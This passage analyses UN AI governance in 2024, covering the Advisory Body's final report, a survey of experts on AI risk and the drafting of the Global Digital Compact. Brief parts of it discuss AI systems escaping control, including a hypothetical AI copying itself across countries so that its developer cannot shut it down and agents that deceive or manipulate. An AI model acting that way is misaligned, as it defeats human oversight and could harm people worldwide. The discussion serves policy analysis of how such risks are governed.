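The Advisory Body's members counted "missed uses" among the problems that governance should solve. These are benefits of AI that people miss because they distrust it, lack what they need to use it, or have governments that manage it badly. The members' table of risks lists "underuse of AI" under the economy, next to overuse.

When a clinic cannot use software that reads X-rays because it lacks steady power, some patients with tuberculosis may go untreated. A register of AI incidents would not record this, because no AI system hurt anyone. In the view of the Advisory Body's members, an assessment of AI should still count the untreated patients.

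This changes how a government would judge a safety rule. If a rule delays a useful system for a year, the government would have to weigh the missed uses against the accidents prevented. But the members also named distrust as a cause of missed uses, so a good safety test might lead more people to use AI. Without estimates of both effects, the concept of missed uses doesn't favour either caution or speed. Those estimates are hard to make, because measuring the benefit of a system that nobody used means guessing what would have happened.

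The Advisory Body had some evidence that poorer countries were missing out. It cited a McKinsey analysis of grants by mostly American foundations for AI projects related to the SDGs. Between 2018 and 2023, only 10 per cent of the grants went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. In its own survey on opportunities, 46 per cent of the experts thought AI would probably bring major progress on the SDGs in richer countries within three years. Only 21 per cent of those who knew about poorer countries expected the same there. Just over 120 people answered, mostly from the networks of the UN and the Advisory Body, and the questions covered only positive effects, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

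### Three meanings of equity

The members used "equity" to mean three things: a say in decisions about AI, access to the enablers, and a share of the benefits. The panel and the dialogue mainly serve participation in decisions, while the network, fund and data framework mainly serve access. No recommendation distributes benefits directly. The members expected benefits to follow from access, with the SDGs guiding investment towards public needs.

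A country can have any one of these without the others. A small state whose diplomats attend every session of the dialogue and help draft its conclusions has a voice, even if its university has no computing power and its hospitals use no AI. If a foreign company then offers its farmers a free advice service and harvests improve, the state has a benefit that it did nothing to produce and would lose if the company withdrew. A neighbour might use the fund to train its own model but have no money to bring it to the villages. It would have the enablers, but its farmers would be no better off.

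Whether a country appears to have succeeded therefore depends on the measure. Attendance at UN meetings would show success in the first state and figures on computing power would show it in the neighbour, but only data on harvests or incomes would show who had gained. Those data are closest to the purpose of the SDGs, but improvements in them are the hardest for an AI programme to claim credit for. Two thirds of the experts in the opportunity survey expected AI to bring no reduction in inequality within three years, either within or between countries.

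### Objections and replies

In an early critique, *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), Global Partners Digital found the result disappointing. The organisation, which works on human rights and digital policy, had supported the Advisory Body's members throughout the process. In the interim report, the Advisory Body had promised to work out what the world needed from AI governance and then design institutions to match. Global Partners Digital thought the final report only filled gaps in a patchwork of AI governance and lacked the procedures needed to reach its goals.

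The members conceded part of this criticism. They wrote that the full details of the data framework were beyond their scope, and they left the fund's design to the proposed AI office. In their defence, they said they had looked for what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Guterres's 2025 tiers answered some of the complaint about vagueness, but The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund to bridge technology* reported that in 2026 he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon.

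On duplication, Global Partners Digital feared "yet another initiative with too little buy-in" in a crowded field. It also worried that an office in New York would draw decisions away from the scattered forums where civil society can take part. The members had already said that the office would "connect rather than reinvent", and that the standards exchange would add no new standards. Those assurances are plausible for the exchange and the network, which rely on existing organisations, but weaker for the fund. In his 2025 report to the United Nations, Guterres listed competition between funds and duplicated administration among the risks as new schemes multiplied, though he thought a pooled fund would reduce overheads.

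Governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation during the Advisory Body's consultations, so its members proposed keeping the office small and the fund voluntary. Guterres later raised the sum, proposing an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, and told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that $3 billion was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN Geneva (2026). That comparison shows that the money exists, but gives companies no reason to contribute. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which also relies on voluntary contributions, raised $57.7 million in 2023, about a sixth of the lowest estimate for the AI fund. Private companies had given the Joint SDG Fund $83,155 in total since 2017.

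Supporters have therefore appealed to self-interest as well as generosity. The members likened the fund to climate finance, in which richer countries help poorer ones because everyone shares the problem. *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024) reports that Wendy Hall, one of the members, made a similar case to The Guardian. The comparison is strongest for safety, since an AI accident or attack can cross borders. It is weaker for a farming model in a local language, because a distant donor has little to gain from it.

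Global Partners Digital also objected to the order of events, wanting institutions to monitor risks and harmonise standards before anyone widened access. The Advisory Body's members proposed to do both at once, with safety testing built into the training and the shared equipment. Waiting would avoid spreading systems that nobody can yet check, but it would also prolong the missed uses, and the countries that already have the least would bear most of the loss.

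## September 2024: how the same report treats loss of control and other severe risks

*Governing AI for Humanity* discusses loss of control mostly at the end, as one of the reasons governments might one day need a stronger institution than any of the seven bodies and arrangements it recommends. Its earlier chapters on risk focus on the people AI was likely to harm within the following year or two. The Advisory Body's members never fully reconciled the two parts.

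### Who is at risk

The members called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too fast. They preferred to start from vulnerability, so that a government would ask who could be hurt, where, and who should be held responsible, as well as what might go wrong. They grouped examples of risk by what was exposed: individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment.

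This approach reveals harms that a technical test can miss. A regulator that starts from children would immediately ask about addiction, self-image and privacy. If it checked only for accuracy and security, it might approve a chatbot without noticing that ten-year-olds find it hard to stop using it. Participants in the members' consultations discussed involving children in the design of AI systems and requiring developers to assess how their systems affect children.

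The approach also strengthens poorer countries' claim to be heard. In its risk survey, the Advisory Body asked experts to say in their own words whom AI might harm over the next 18 months. Of the 188 who gave usable answers, 46 mentioned the global South and 43 mentioned marginalised communities. The Body's members concluded that without broad representation, governments could set an agenda that misses the concerns of parts of humanity.

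Asking who is vulnerable does not help a government decide what to do when the answer is everyone. If an AI system copied itself onto computers in dozens of countries and its developer could not shut it down, a government would need to know what the system can do, how anyone could stop it, and whether the developer could have found the fault before release. Those questions are about the hazard, but the members wanted to shift attention from the hazard to the people exposed to it.

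None of the four headings has an entry for losing control of an AI system or for a threat to humanity as a whole. The nearest entries are scattered. "Loss of human autonomy" is listed under individual dignity, the interaction of AI with chemical, biological and nuclear systems is under personal health and safety, and the stability of critical infrastructure is under the economy. A ministry could assess each of these without considering whether one AI system could threaten them all at once.

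The approach can partly cover severe risks. The members also wanted to look at risk from the perspective of "the commons", the things everybody shares, and humanity's survival could count as one of them. A global disaster would also hurt some people more than others, since a country with few engineers and unreliable power would take longer to recover. People not yet born are harder to include. The members warned in their conclusion against passing AI's risks on to future generations, but did not list those generations under any of the four headings.

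### What 348 experts feared in May 2024

The survey, which the members called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, is their main evidence of what experts feared. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries took part. They rated, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), how worried they were that harm in each of 14 areas would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned about AI harms overall.

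| Area of harm | Experts concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78 per cent |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75 per cent |
| Inequality arising from who controls and owns AI | 74 per cent |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72 per cent |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67 per cent |
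| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65 per cent |
| Human rights violations, errors in critical fields, harm to customers, intellectual property, the environment, workers | More than half in each area |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | Fewer than half |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | Fewer than half |

The survey included loss of control in its category of unintended autonomous actions. Its examples for the category were people losing control of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and agents that deceive or manipulate, and it excluded autonomous weapons. Of the experts who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on AI risk by 2025.

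The 18 months ended in November 2025, so an expert who thought that people would probably lose control of AI in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". The result shows that fewer than half of the experts were worried about loss of control getting substantially worse by late 2025. It does not show that most thought it unlikely, or less important than disinformation. The wording also favours existing harms, because disinformation can easily spread further in 18 months, while a harm that nobody has yet suffered has to appear first. The experts did not rate how bad each harm would be, so widespread fake videos and a small chance of disaster could get the same score.

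UN bodies have since given loss of control more prominence. The Scientific Panel warned about it in July 2026, and the United Nations' *AI explained* lists it among the dangers that worry experts, alongside deepfakes and crime.

The percentages also can't be treated as an estimate of what AI experts in general think, because of how the envoy's staff found respondents. They invited people from their own networks and those of the Advisory Body, including participants in its consultations, and added others whom early respondents recommended. They did not publish the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate a response rate. A UN library record calls the survey the most comprehensive global scan of AI risks to date, which may be true of its geographical reach. Of the 348 respondents, 127 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI, and they were less concerned than the others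 about most areas.

Comparisons within the sample are somewhat more useful. About half the experts were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which for this purpose included the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. They rated unintended autonomous actions 2.95 on average, while experts from the rest of the world rated them 3.28. The two groups differed slightly more on only one risk, errors in critical fields, such as a wrong diagnosis from a medical AI system.

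Experts from outside the Western group gave higher ratings in 12 of the 14 areas, so part of the gap on autonomous actions may reflect a general tendency to give higher ratings. But the average gap across all areas was only about 0.13 points, less than half of that gap. Occupation may explain some of the rest, since more non-Western experts worked in government or universities and fewer in business.

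The gap still counts against the view that loss of control is a rich country's worry that distracts from the needs of poor ones. But non-Western experts rated the danger at only 3.28, their second-lowest average. In the main text, the members used regional differences in general to argue for including more countries, but they reported this one only in an annex.

### Extinction and the near term

The members mentioned extinction in one passage, which appears in the executive summary and, slightly reworded, in the body. They had met people who expected boundless benefits from AI, and others who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". A footnote links to a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company leaders said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The members wrote that they did not know which future was more likely and had focused on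 "near-term opportunities and risks", based on science.

The focus on near-term harms is reasonable, since the members had only a year and those were the harms for which they could find evidence and agreement. At least two members, Yi Zeng and Jaan Tallinn, took extinction seriously. Zeng had raised it in the Security Council, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds research on existential risk.

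The members' framing of the choice is less convincing. They put extinction at one end of a scale and boundless benefits at the other, which makes a middle position seem sensible. But someone can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to prepare for it, as they do for pandemics. An appeal to science is a fair reason to leave out predictions that nobody can check, but a weaker one for setting aside a danger on which the science is unsettled. The members also wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will develop, and they used this to argue for global governance.

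The same focus is visible in the members' "deep dives" with experts, which ran from 29 March to 24 May 2024. The annex lists 19 sessions, one more than the members counted in their text, on 15 subjects:

- education, children, gender, health and the future of work;
- agriculture (two sessions) and the environment;
- intellectual property, data, standards (two sessions), and open-source AI and the direction of the technology;
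- peace and security (three sessions), and the rule of law, human rights and democracy;
- faith, and the impact of AI on society.

None of the titles mentions loss of control or catastrophic risk, but titles are weak evidence of what people discussed. Both subjects could have come up in the sessions on security, standards and open-source AI.

The members' firmest demands were about security. They wrote that AI should not make decisions to kill, and that states should set red lines for unlawful uses, including systems that select and attack targets autonomously. They urged states to follow up on calls to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, which 120 member states supported. They also wanted controls to keep powerful and potentially autonomous systems away from criminals and terrorists. These demands mostly address severe harm from people who use AI as a weapon, rather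 than from systems that act against their operators' wishes. The members came closer to the second problem in their text on safety standards, where they included reliability and interpretability, meaning that people can work out why a system does what it does.

### Why the members did not recommend an agency

Guterres had asked the Advisory Body's members to consider a new international agency for AI. When he told reporters in 2023 that he would appoint the Advisory Body, he said he would react favourably to such an agency, according to SecurityWeek. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2024) noted that the final report stopped short of recommending the agency he had sought.

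The members wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in one. People who commented on the interim report had said that states would first have to accept obligations in a treaty, because inspectors need rules to check compliance against. But some of those consulted wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth".

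The lack of appetite is political and doesn't show how large the danger is. The members had gathered little evidence that could settle whether anyone had made the case. Their survey looked 18 months ahead, and they had held no consultation specifically on loss of control.

The members looked at how governments had dealt with other dangerous technologies. The example closest to loss of control comes from 1975, when limits on gene-splicing research tied a laboratory's level of containment to the estimated risk of the experiment, and essentially ruled out some experiments that nobody could be sure of containing. These rules guarded against accidents as well as misuse. The members thought AI research might one day need a similar red line.

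The members were more doubtful about the comparison with nuclear weapons, which are expensive to build and difficult to hide, because they expected AI weapons to be neither. In a footnote, they observed that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, but the most advanced systems, which are arguably the most important to control, keep getting more expensive. An agency might therefore be able to find the newest systems, because few organisations could afford to build them, but it would have much more difficulty a few years later, when many more could afford to copy them. The members added that red lines would work only if countries everywhere accepted them and someone checked compliance, which supports their case for including poorer countries.

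### What could change the answer

If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, the members wrote, states might need an agency after all. They suggested three possible thresholds for starting formal work on one:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
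- signs of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, which the members did not see in the systems of 2024.

The members treated loss of control more directly here than anywhere in their chapters on risk. On paper, the threshold for uncontrollable systems is low, because it requires only the prospect of one, not an accident. But the members didn't say how to measure any of the thresholds or who would judge when AI had crossed one. They left the decision to member states, any of which could argue that the prospect was still remote.

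The members warned that because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that begins only when a threat emerges may come too late. To monitor the risks, they said, the scientific panel could commission research on the thresholds, and governments could tell one another about serious incidents at the policy dialogue. Oddly, the members suggested including the research in the panel's quarterly digests on AI and the SDGs.

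Monitoring helps only if there is time to act after a warning. The members themselves wrote that states first restricted chemical weapons in 1899 but did not conclude the convention banning them until 1993. An AI treaty might take less time, but the members did not propose drafting one in advance or agreeing beforehand on what would happen once AI crossed a threshold. One reason to wait is that an agency set up too early might enforce the wrong rules. The members also concluded from climate change that governments need a shared scientific understanding before they will accept a common policy. But they wrote that the world had acted late on climate change, so the example also supports preparing earlier.

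Some of their other models need no treaty. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money-laundering, and it works through peer review and reputational damage to countries that fail to comply. Civil aviation has a treaty body, but governments enforce its safety standards by restricting access to their markets. Countries could likewise refuse AI systems that had not passed a safety audit, without waiting for a new agency. This would affect what companies sell, but it would do little about an accident with a system still being tested.

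In another footnote, the members raised a ban on developing uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems, but only as a topic that governments, companies and civil society could debate. Such a ban would go far beyond the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments promised mainly to study risks and develop their own policies.

They were more specific about what a future agency might do:

1. develop standards and norms for AI safety;
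2. monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
3. receive and investigate reports of incidents and misuse;
4. verify compliance with international obligations;
5. coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents;
6. promote international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

Most of this list is about preventing or responding to harm. Cooperation on peaceful uses would bring development into the same institution, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

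Some safety work was to begin without an agency. Among the first-year tasks for the proposed AI office, the members named one initial priority for the policy dialogue: setting out risk thresholds and safety frameworks across countries. A risk threshold here is the level of danger from an AI system at which a developer or government should act, for instance by holding back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Agreeing on such levels would also have given governments a better basis for deciding when an agency was necessary.

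The members thought the UN could be a more stable forum for this work than the AI safety summits. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit six months later. The UN's membership does not change from one meeting to the next, although states might take longer to agree on anything as technical as a risk threshold in a dialogue open to all of them.

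### Reactions from the press, safety researchers and rights advocates

*AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024), a story by the news agency AFP that ran in The Star, contained little about loss of control. It highlighted disinformation, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and the use of AI by criminals and terrorists, though it did end with the members' warning about waiting too long.

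The most pessimistic safety researchers start from a premise that the members declined to adopt. Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of extinction from AI. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, was not a response to the UN, but it shows how wide the disagreement is. They believe that AI systems will probably soon outperform human experts at every kind of intellectual work, and that the default course has a high likelihood of ending in catastrophe, including human extinction. The dangers they name are failure to control powerful AI, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian governments that nobody can remove.

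Anyone who accepts that forecast will find monitoring far too weak, because institutions able to stop dangerous development would have to exist before the warning signs were indisputable. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or too uncertain to estimate, can reasonably prefer the members' approach, which requires little and still allows an agency to be created later. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely loss of control is and how much warning the world would get.

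Global Partners Digital criticised the final report on human rights grounds. It thought the members had given less weight than in their interim report to aligning national rules with shared norms, and more to international cooperation in general. It called this an error if the aim was accountability, and wanted the new arrangements tied to human rights standards and the bodies that oversee them. The members could reply that they had put human rights at the centre of AI governance and wanted international law to guide the scientific panel in deciding which risks were relevant. The organisation objected that they had not built this principle into the institutions they proposed.

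Safety researchers could agree with the organisation that risk monitoring should come before wider access, but they and rights advocates would need different information. A monitor looking for discrimination in hiring software needs records of the software's decisions and the people it rejected, while one looking for early signs of lost control needs access to models that companies have not yet released. The members' seven recommendations would not have given any UN body the power to demand those records or that access.

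## September 2024: the Global Digital Compact and its commitments for 2030

In the Compact, governments agreed to carry out dozens of commitments on internet access, skills and data by 2030. On AI, they agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, but promised no money and set no targets for 2030.

### From the first draft to adoption

Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations as co-facilitators, drafting the text and looking for compromises. *Global Digital Compact ‘zero draft’* (2024), a slide deck from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, lists 15 meetings since February 2023, with over 5,000 participants, and more than 400 written contributions. The co-facilitators released the first version, known as the zero draft, on 1 April 2024 and revisions in May and June.

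They sent the third revision, dated 11 July, to governments without publishing it, under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. Objectors by the 16 July deadline included the European Union, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, according to the blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). Only governments took part in the talks that followed. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by the internet research group DNSRF, describes the next open consultation, on 22 August, as a series of two-minute statements. Outsiders can compare the drafts, but because the talks were closed, they usually can't tell which government asked for a change.

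The General Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 at its Summit of the Future, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Before the adoption, Russia's delegate proposed an amendment to the Pact stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. According to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, the delegate of the Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. His motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that China abstained but welcomed the Compact the next day.

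The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. The Russian news agency TASS reported that Russia distanced itself from the consensus. Argentina did too, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*.

### Five objectives in the non-military domain

In paragraph 4, governments limited the whole Compact to "the non-military domain". The June draft had applied this limit only to certain passages, including those on AI and cybersecurity. The Compact therefore doesn't cover autonomous weapons or AI used in nuclear command. It would still cover a civilian system that its developer could no longer control.

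The adopted text, the United Nations' *Annex I*, has five objectives:

1. close all digital divides and speed up progress on the SDGs;
2. expand inclusion in the digital economy and its benefits;
3. foster an inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights;
4. advance responsible, equitable and interoperable approaches to governing data;
5. enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity.

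Under the first two objectives, governments made 31 commitments for 2030. Each ends with one or more SDG numbers in brackets. The commitment to connect schools and hospitals, for example, is marked 3 (health) and 4 (education). The compact also labels its human rights commitments, and even a promise not to restrict the flow of information unlawfully is marked "all SDGs".

The tags make the development criterion explicit, because each one names a purpose that a digital measure should serve. They are less useful for measuring success, because each refers to a whole Sustainable Development Goal rather than to one of the 169 targets, and the commitment on environmental sustainability has nine tags. Readers can't tell from the tags how much health or schooling should improve by 2030.

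### Which commitments people could check in 2030

For a few of the commitments, an outsider could establish fairly easily whether governments had kept their word:

- connecting all schools and hospitals to the internet (SDGs 3 and 4);
- setting up national digital skills strategies (SDGs 4 and 5);
- carrying out national surveys of digital inclusion, with figures broken down by income, sex, age, disability and other characteristics (SDGs 5 and 10);
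- deciding on safeguards for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments (SDG 16).

Only the first of these is a result that people would notice in their lives, since a government can publish a skills strategy without training anyone.

Other commitments have no threshold, so almost any outcome would satisfy them:

- broadband prices "accessible to the widest section of the population" (SDGs 1 and 9);
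- basic digital skills for "as many as possible" (SDGs 4 and 5);
- more investment in digital public goods and infrastructure, with no amount or starting figure (SDG 17);
- promoting technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" (SDG 17);
- developing and maintaining open AI models that benefit society as a whole (SDGs 8, 9 and 10).

The best-known promise, to connect the remaining 2.6 billion people, is harder to classify. Read literally, the compact commits governments by 2030 to develop financing mechanisms and incentives for connecting them. The promise to connect everyone appears in the preceding paragraph, which has no deadline. A government could therefore launch a financing scheme in 2029 and say it had kept its word while millions of its citizens were still offline. The number of people online is a better test, and statisticians already estimate it, but it is a world total for which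 no single government is accountable.

Progress would have been easier to check under earlier drafts of the Compact. In April the co-facilitators proposed a minimum connection speed of 10 megabits per second everywhere, and entry-level broadband for less than 2 per cent of the average income of the poorest 40 per cent of each population. They also wanted 80 per cent of people to have basic digital skills and 60 per cent to have intermediate or advanced ones. The speed target was gone by June and the others by July. Only a minority of the final commitments can be measured, although the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, called the Compact's objectives "quantifiable and measurable".

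By June, the co-facilitators had added open AI models to the commitment on digital public goods, which are software, data, standards and content that anyone can freely use and adapt. A university in a poor country could adapt such a model to a local language without buying a licence. By September, governments had added that digital public goods should comply with applicable laws and "do no harm". But a developer can't recall a model once other people have copied it, and a user may be able to remove its safeguards. Models would therefore need to be tested against this condition before release, and the Compact doesn't provide a test. The commitment is also a weak measure of progress, since developers had published many open models before 2024.

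### Objective 5, paragraph by paragraph

The Compact's AI objective covers paragraphs 50 to 63. Its wording changed little after the July draft, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), except in the last paragraph, which is about funding.

Paragraphs 50 to 54 set out principles for AI. Governments want a "risk-based" approach in which all countries have full and equal representation. They see an urgent need to assess how AI could affect sustainable development and people's wellbeing and rights. They will take UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics into account, help developing countries build AI capacity, and address harm to jobs and the environment.

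In paragraph 55 of the Compact, member states commit to assessing where AI is heading, making national approaches to governance more compatible, building capacity, and promoting transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight".

Paragraph 56 has the firmest commitments. Governments will establish a scientific panel, with regionally balanced membership, to assess AI's impact, risks and opportunities using existing research. They will also start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and others and held alongside existing UN meetings. They did not specify how often the panel should report or the dialogue meet. In paragraph 57 they left the details to further negotiations, which ended with a resolution in August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

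The next five paragraphs make looser commitments, and a government could cite a single workshop as evidence that it had met any of them. Governments call on standards bodies to work together on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights (58), and promise to promote AI that protects linguistic and cultural diversity (59). They encourage partnerships to provide training programmes and wider access to open models, training data and compute (60). They will use existing UN channels to build skills in high-performance computing (61), and promote cooperation on affordable compute and good data sets, including among developing countries (62).

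In paragraph 63, governments encourage investment in AI capacity, particularly from companies and philanthropists, but set no deadline for contributing money themselves. They also invite the Secretary-General to propose voluntary financing options, taking into account the Advisory Body's idea of a global fund. His report on the options was due during the Assembly's seventy-ninth session, which ended in September 2025.

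### Risk and human oversight

The Compact does not mention catastrophe, extinction or loss of control over AI. The closest passage is in paragraph 3, where governments recognise that emerging technologies bring "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", a phrase broad enough to include an AI system that nobody can stop. In the same paragraph, they recognise the need to ensure human oversight of technology in ways that advance sustainable development and human rights.

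Paragraph 8(i) of the Compact is more useful to someone worried about control. It calls for "effective human oversight" throughout a technology's life, including design, testing, use and decommissioning. This goes further than the fifth paragraph of the March 2024 resolution, which covers only the use of AI systems.

But governments did not define "effective". A government could meet the standard by having an official review an algorithm's decisions on welfare payments, without asking whether anyone could shut down a more capable system. The principle would affect companies, which do most of the advanced development, only if governments wrote it into national law.

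### What happened to risk and money between April and September

The UN's April draft went further on both subjects than the text governments adopted.

| Version | AI risk | Money for AI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Panel reports every six months and gives early warning when necessary; dialogue includes AI safety institutes and promotes standards from the safety summits | A global fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025 |
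| May | No early warning; panel contributes to measures for reducing risk; yearly contact group of officials responsible for AI safety and governance | The same fund and amount |
| June | Panel reports yearly, with no work on reducing risk; yearly dialogue among states; human oversight added to the aims for AI | A fund without an amount |
| July | No reporting schedule; "safety standards" and "risk management" removed from the aims; oversight extended to testing and decommissioning | No fund; the Secretary-General to develop financing options |
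| September | Almost the same as July | The options to be voluntary and to consider the Advisory Body's fund |

The biggest loss on safety is the panel's early-warning role. In April the co-facilitators wanted its scientists to alert governments between reports, which would matter most for a fast-moving danger, but the UN's May draft dropped this task. In May the co-facilitators also proposed a yearly contact group, which would have given safety officials a regular place to compare how they manage risk, but they replaced it with a general dialogue in June.

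That change was defensible because few governments had an AI safety institute in 2024, so a meeting of specialists might have left most countries with little to contribute. A dialogue open to everyone fits the Compact's principle of inclusion better, although it is less suited to technical work on safety.

Some language on risk became stronger. The phrase "risk-based" first appeared in May, and the passages on human oversight were in place by the UN's June draft. But these are principles, whereas the deleted passages had assigned work to particular people on a schedule.

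Proposed funding for AI shrank over the same months. The fund in the April draft would have depended on voluntary contributions, and its $100 million was less than a third of the Advisory Body's lowest estimate of what a fund would need each year. But it would have let people compare what donors gave with a published target. In June the co-facilitators also wrote that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means, but that sentence was missing from the July draft. The drafts weakened the commitments on both safety and development finance, so they don't suggest that governments gave up safety in exchange for finance.

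They also weakened the UN's claim to lead. Its role in AI governance went from "central" in April to "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" from July. In April the co-facilitators planned yearly progress reports and a high-level review every two years, but by July they had settled on one review, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

### The Compact and the seven recommendations

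The panel, dialogue and fund appear in both the Compact and the Advisory Body's final report, but they can't have originated in that report because all three were already in the Compact's April draft. They may have come from the interim report of December 2023 or from Guterres's own proposals.

| Advisory Body's recommendation | What governments agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Agreed, without a reporting schedule |
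| 2. Policy dialogue, twice a year | Agreed, without a set frequency |
| 3. AI standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to cooperate; no exchange |
| 4. Capacity development network | Encouragement of partnerships; no network |
| 5. Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options |
| 6. Global AI data framework | A UN working group on data governance in general |
| 7. AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a proposal for an office on digital technology in general |

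Governments fully accepted only the two proposals for discussion and assessment, which cost little and leave each state free to ignore the result. The proposals that would have moved computing power, data or money to poorer countries became requests, encouragement or further talks. The Compact's institutions do more to give countries a say in AI governance than to give them access to AI, even though access dominates its stated goals.

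### Objections and replies

Several critics thought the Compact offered too little financing for its goals. In its *Comments to the Global Digital Compact Third Revision* (2024), the South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, called the Compact a step towards equitable digital transformation but wrote that closing the divides would take more financing and stronger international cooperation. IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on digital justice, put "silence on development financing stimulus" first among five gaps in its *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3*.

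The Compact asks the Secretary-General for financing options and calls for more development aid to go to digital projects. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024), officials told the Assembly that Guterres would submit proposals in 2025 for the resources needed to carry out the Pact. Neither the Compact's provisions nor the planned proposals guaranteed new money for poorer countries.

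In April, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2024) doubted that the proposed panel, fund, web portal and regular reviews would meet people's expectations. It wanted the UN to use existing forums and SDG measuring tools instead of duplicating them. The final text partly follows this advice. It places a dialogue alongside existing meetings and includes no separate fund, but it also has fewer ways to track progress.

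Opinion of the compact's treatment of human rights became less favourable as the text changed. In April, Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) applauded the co-facilitators for making human rights a principle that runs through every objective. By 19 July, the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) expressed concern about the text on rights and noted that the third revision was still unpublished.

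Internet shutdowns were one point of dispute. Under the July draft, governments were to refrain from shutdowns, and any restriction on access had to be lawful, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. DNSRF found that the August draft had replaced those tests with a reference to national legislation that complies with international law. The adopted text omits both the tests and the reference to national legislation, and contains only a promise to refrain from shutdowns and from measures that target internet access. This is stricter in one respect, because it has no exception for national law, but it gives courts and campaigners no test for judging lesser restrictions.

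Industry and Russia disagreed about who should take part in decisions. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, warned that the Global Dialogue could sideline everyone outside government unless states ran it more inclusively. Russia objected that the Compact put non-state participants on the same level as states. The compromise wording welcomes companies and civil society "in their respective roles and responsibilities" and leaves the disagreement to later negotiations.

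### Two rejected amendments in November 2024

The argument resumed within ten weeks, when the Assembly's Second Committee considered the annual resolution on information and communications technology for sustainable development on 26 November. Uganda had introduced the resolution for the Group of 77 and China. Western governments tried to add language from the Compact but lost both votes.

Hungary proposed the first amendment on behalf of the European Union (United Nations, *Hungary*, 2024). It opened with words from paragraph 5 of the Compact, which bases digital cooperation on international law, including human rights law. The committee rejected it by 100 votes to 66, with one abstention. The American amendment (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2024) repeated paragraph 28 of the Compact almost word for word. That paragraph describes the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting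 where companies and civil society sit alongside governments, as the primary place to discuss how the internet is run. The committee rejected this amendment by 107 votes to 57, with five abstentions.

Of the two countries that had led the negotiations on the Compact, Sweden voted for both amendments and Zambia voted against both, according to the committee's report, the United Nations' *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2024). Argentina, which had dissociated itself from the Compact, voted for the American amendment.

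A delegation that accepts an amendment's wording may still vote against it, to object to a late change or to support its bloc's draft. Uruguay's delegate asked for consistency between what states had agreed in September and what they now put in resolutions, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. Neither amendment mentioned AI, so the votes do not show that support for the panel or the dialogue had weakened. They do show that agreeing to the Compact did not oblige a government to accept the same sentence again two months later. The committee then approved the Group of 77's resolution without a vote, though Russia again distanced itself from the consensus.

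## 2025 to December 2026: the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the end of consensus

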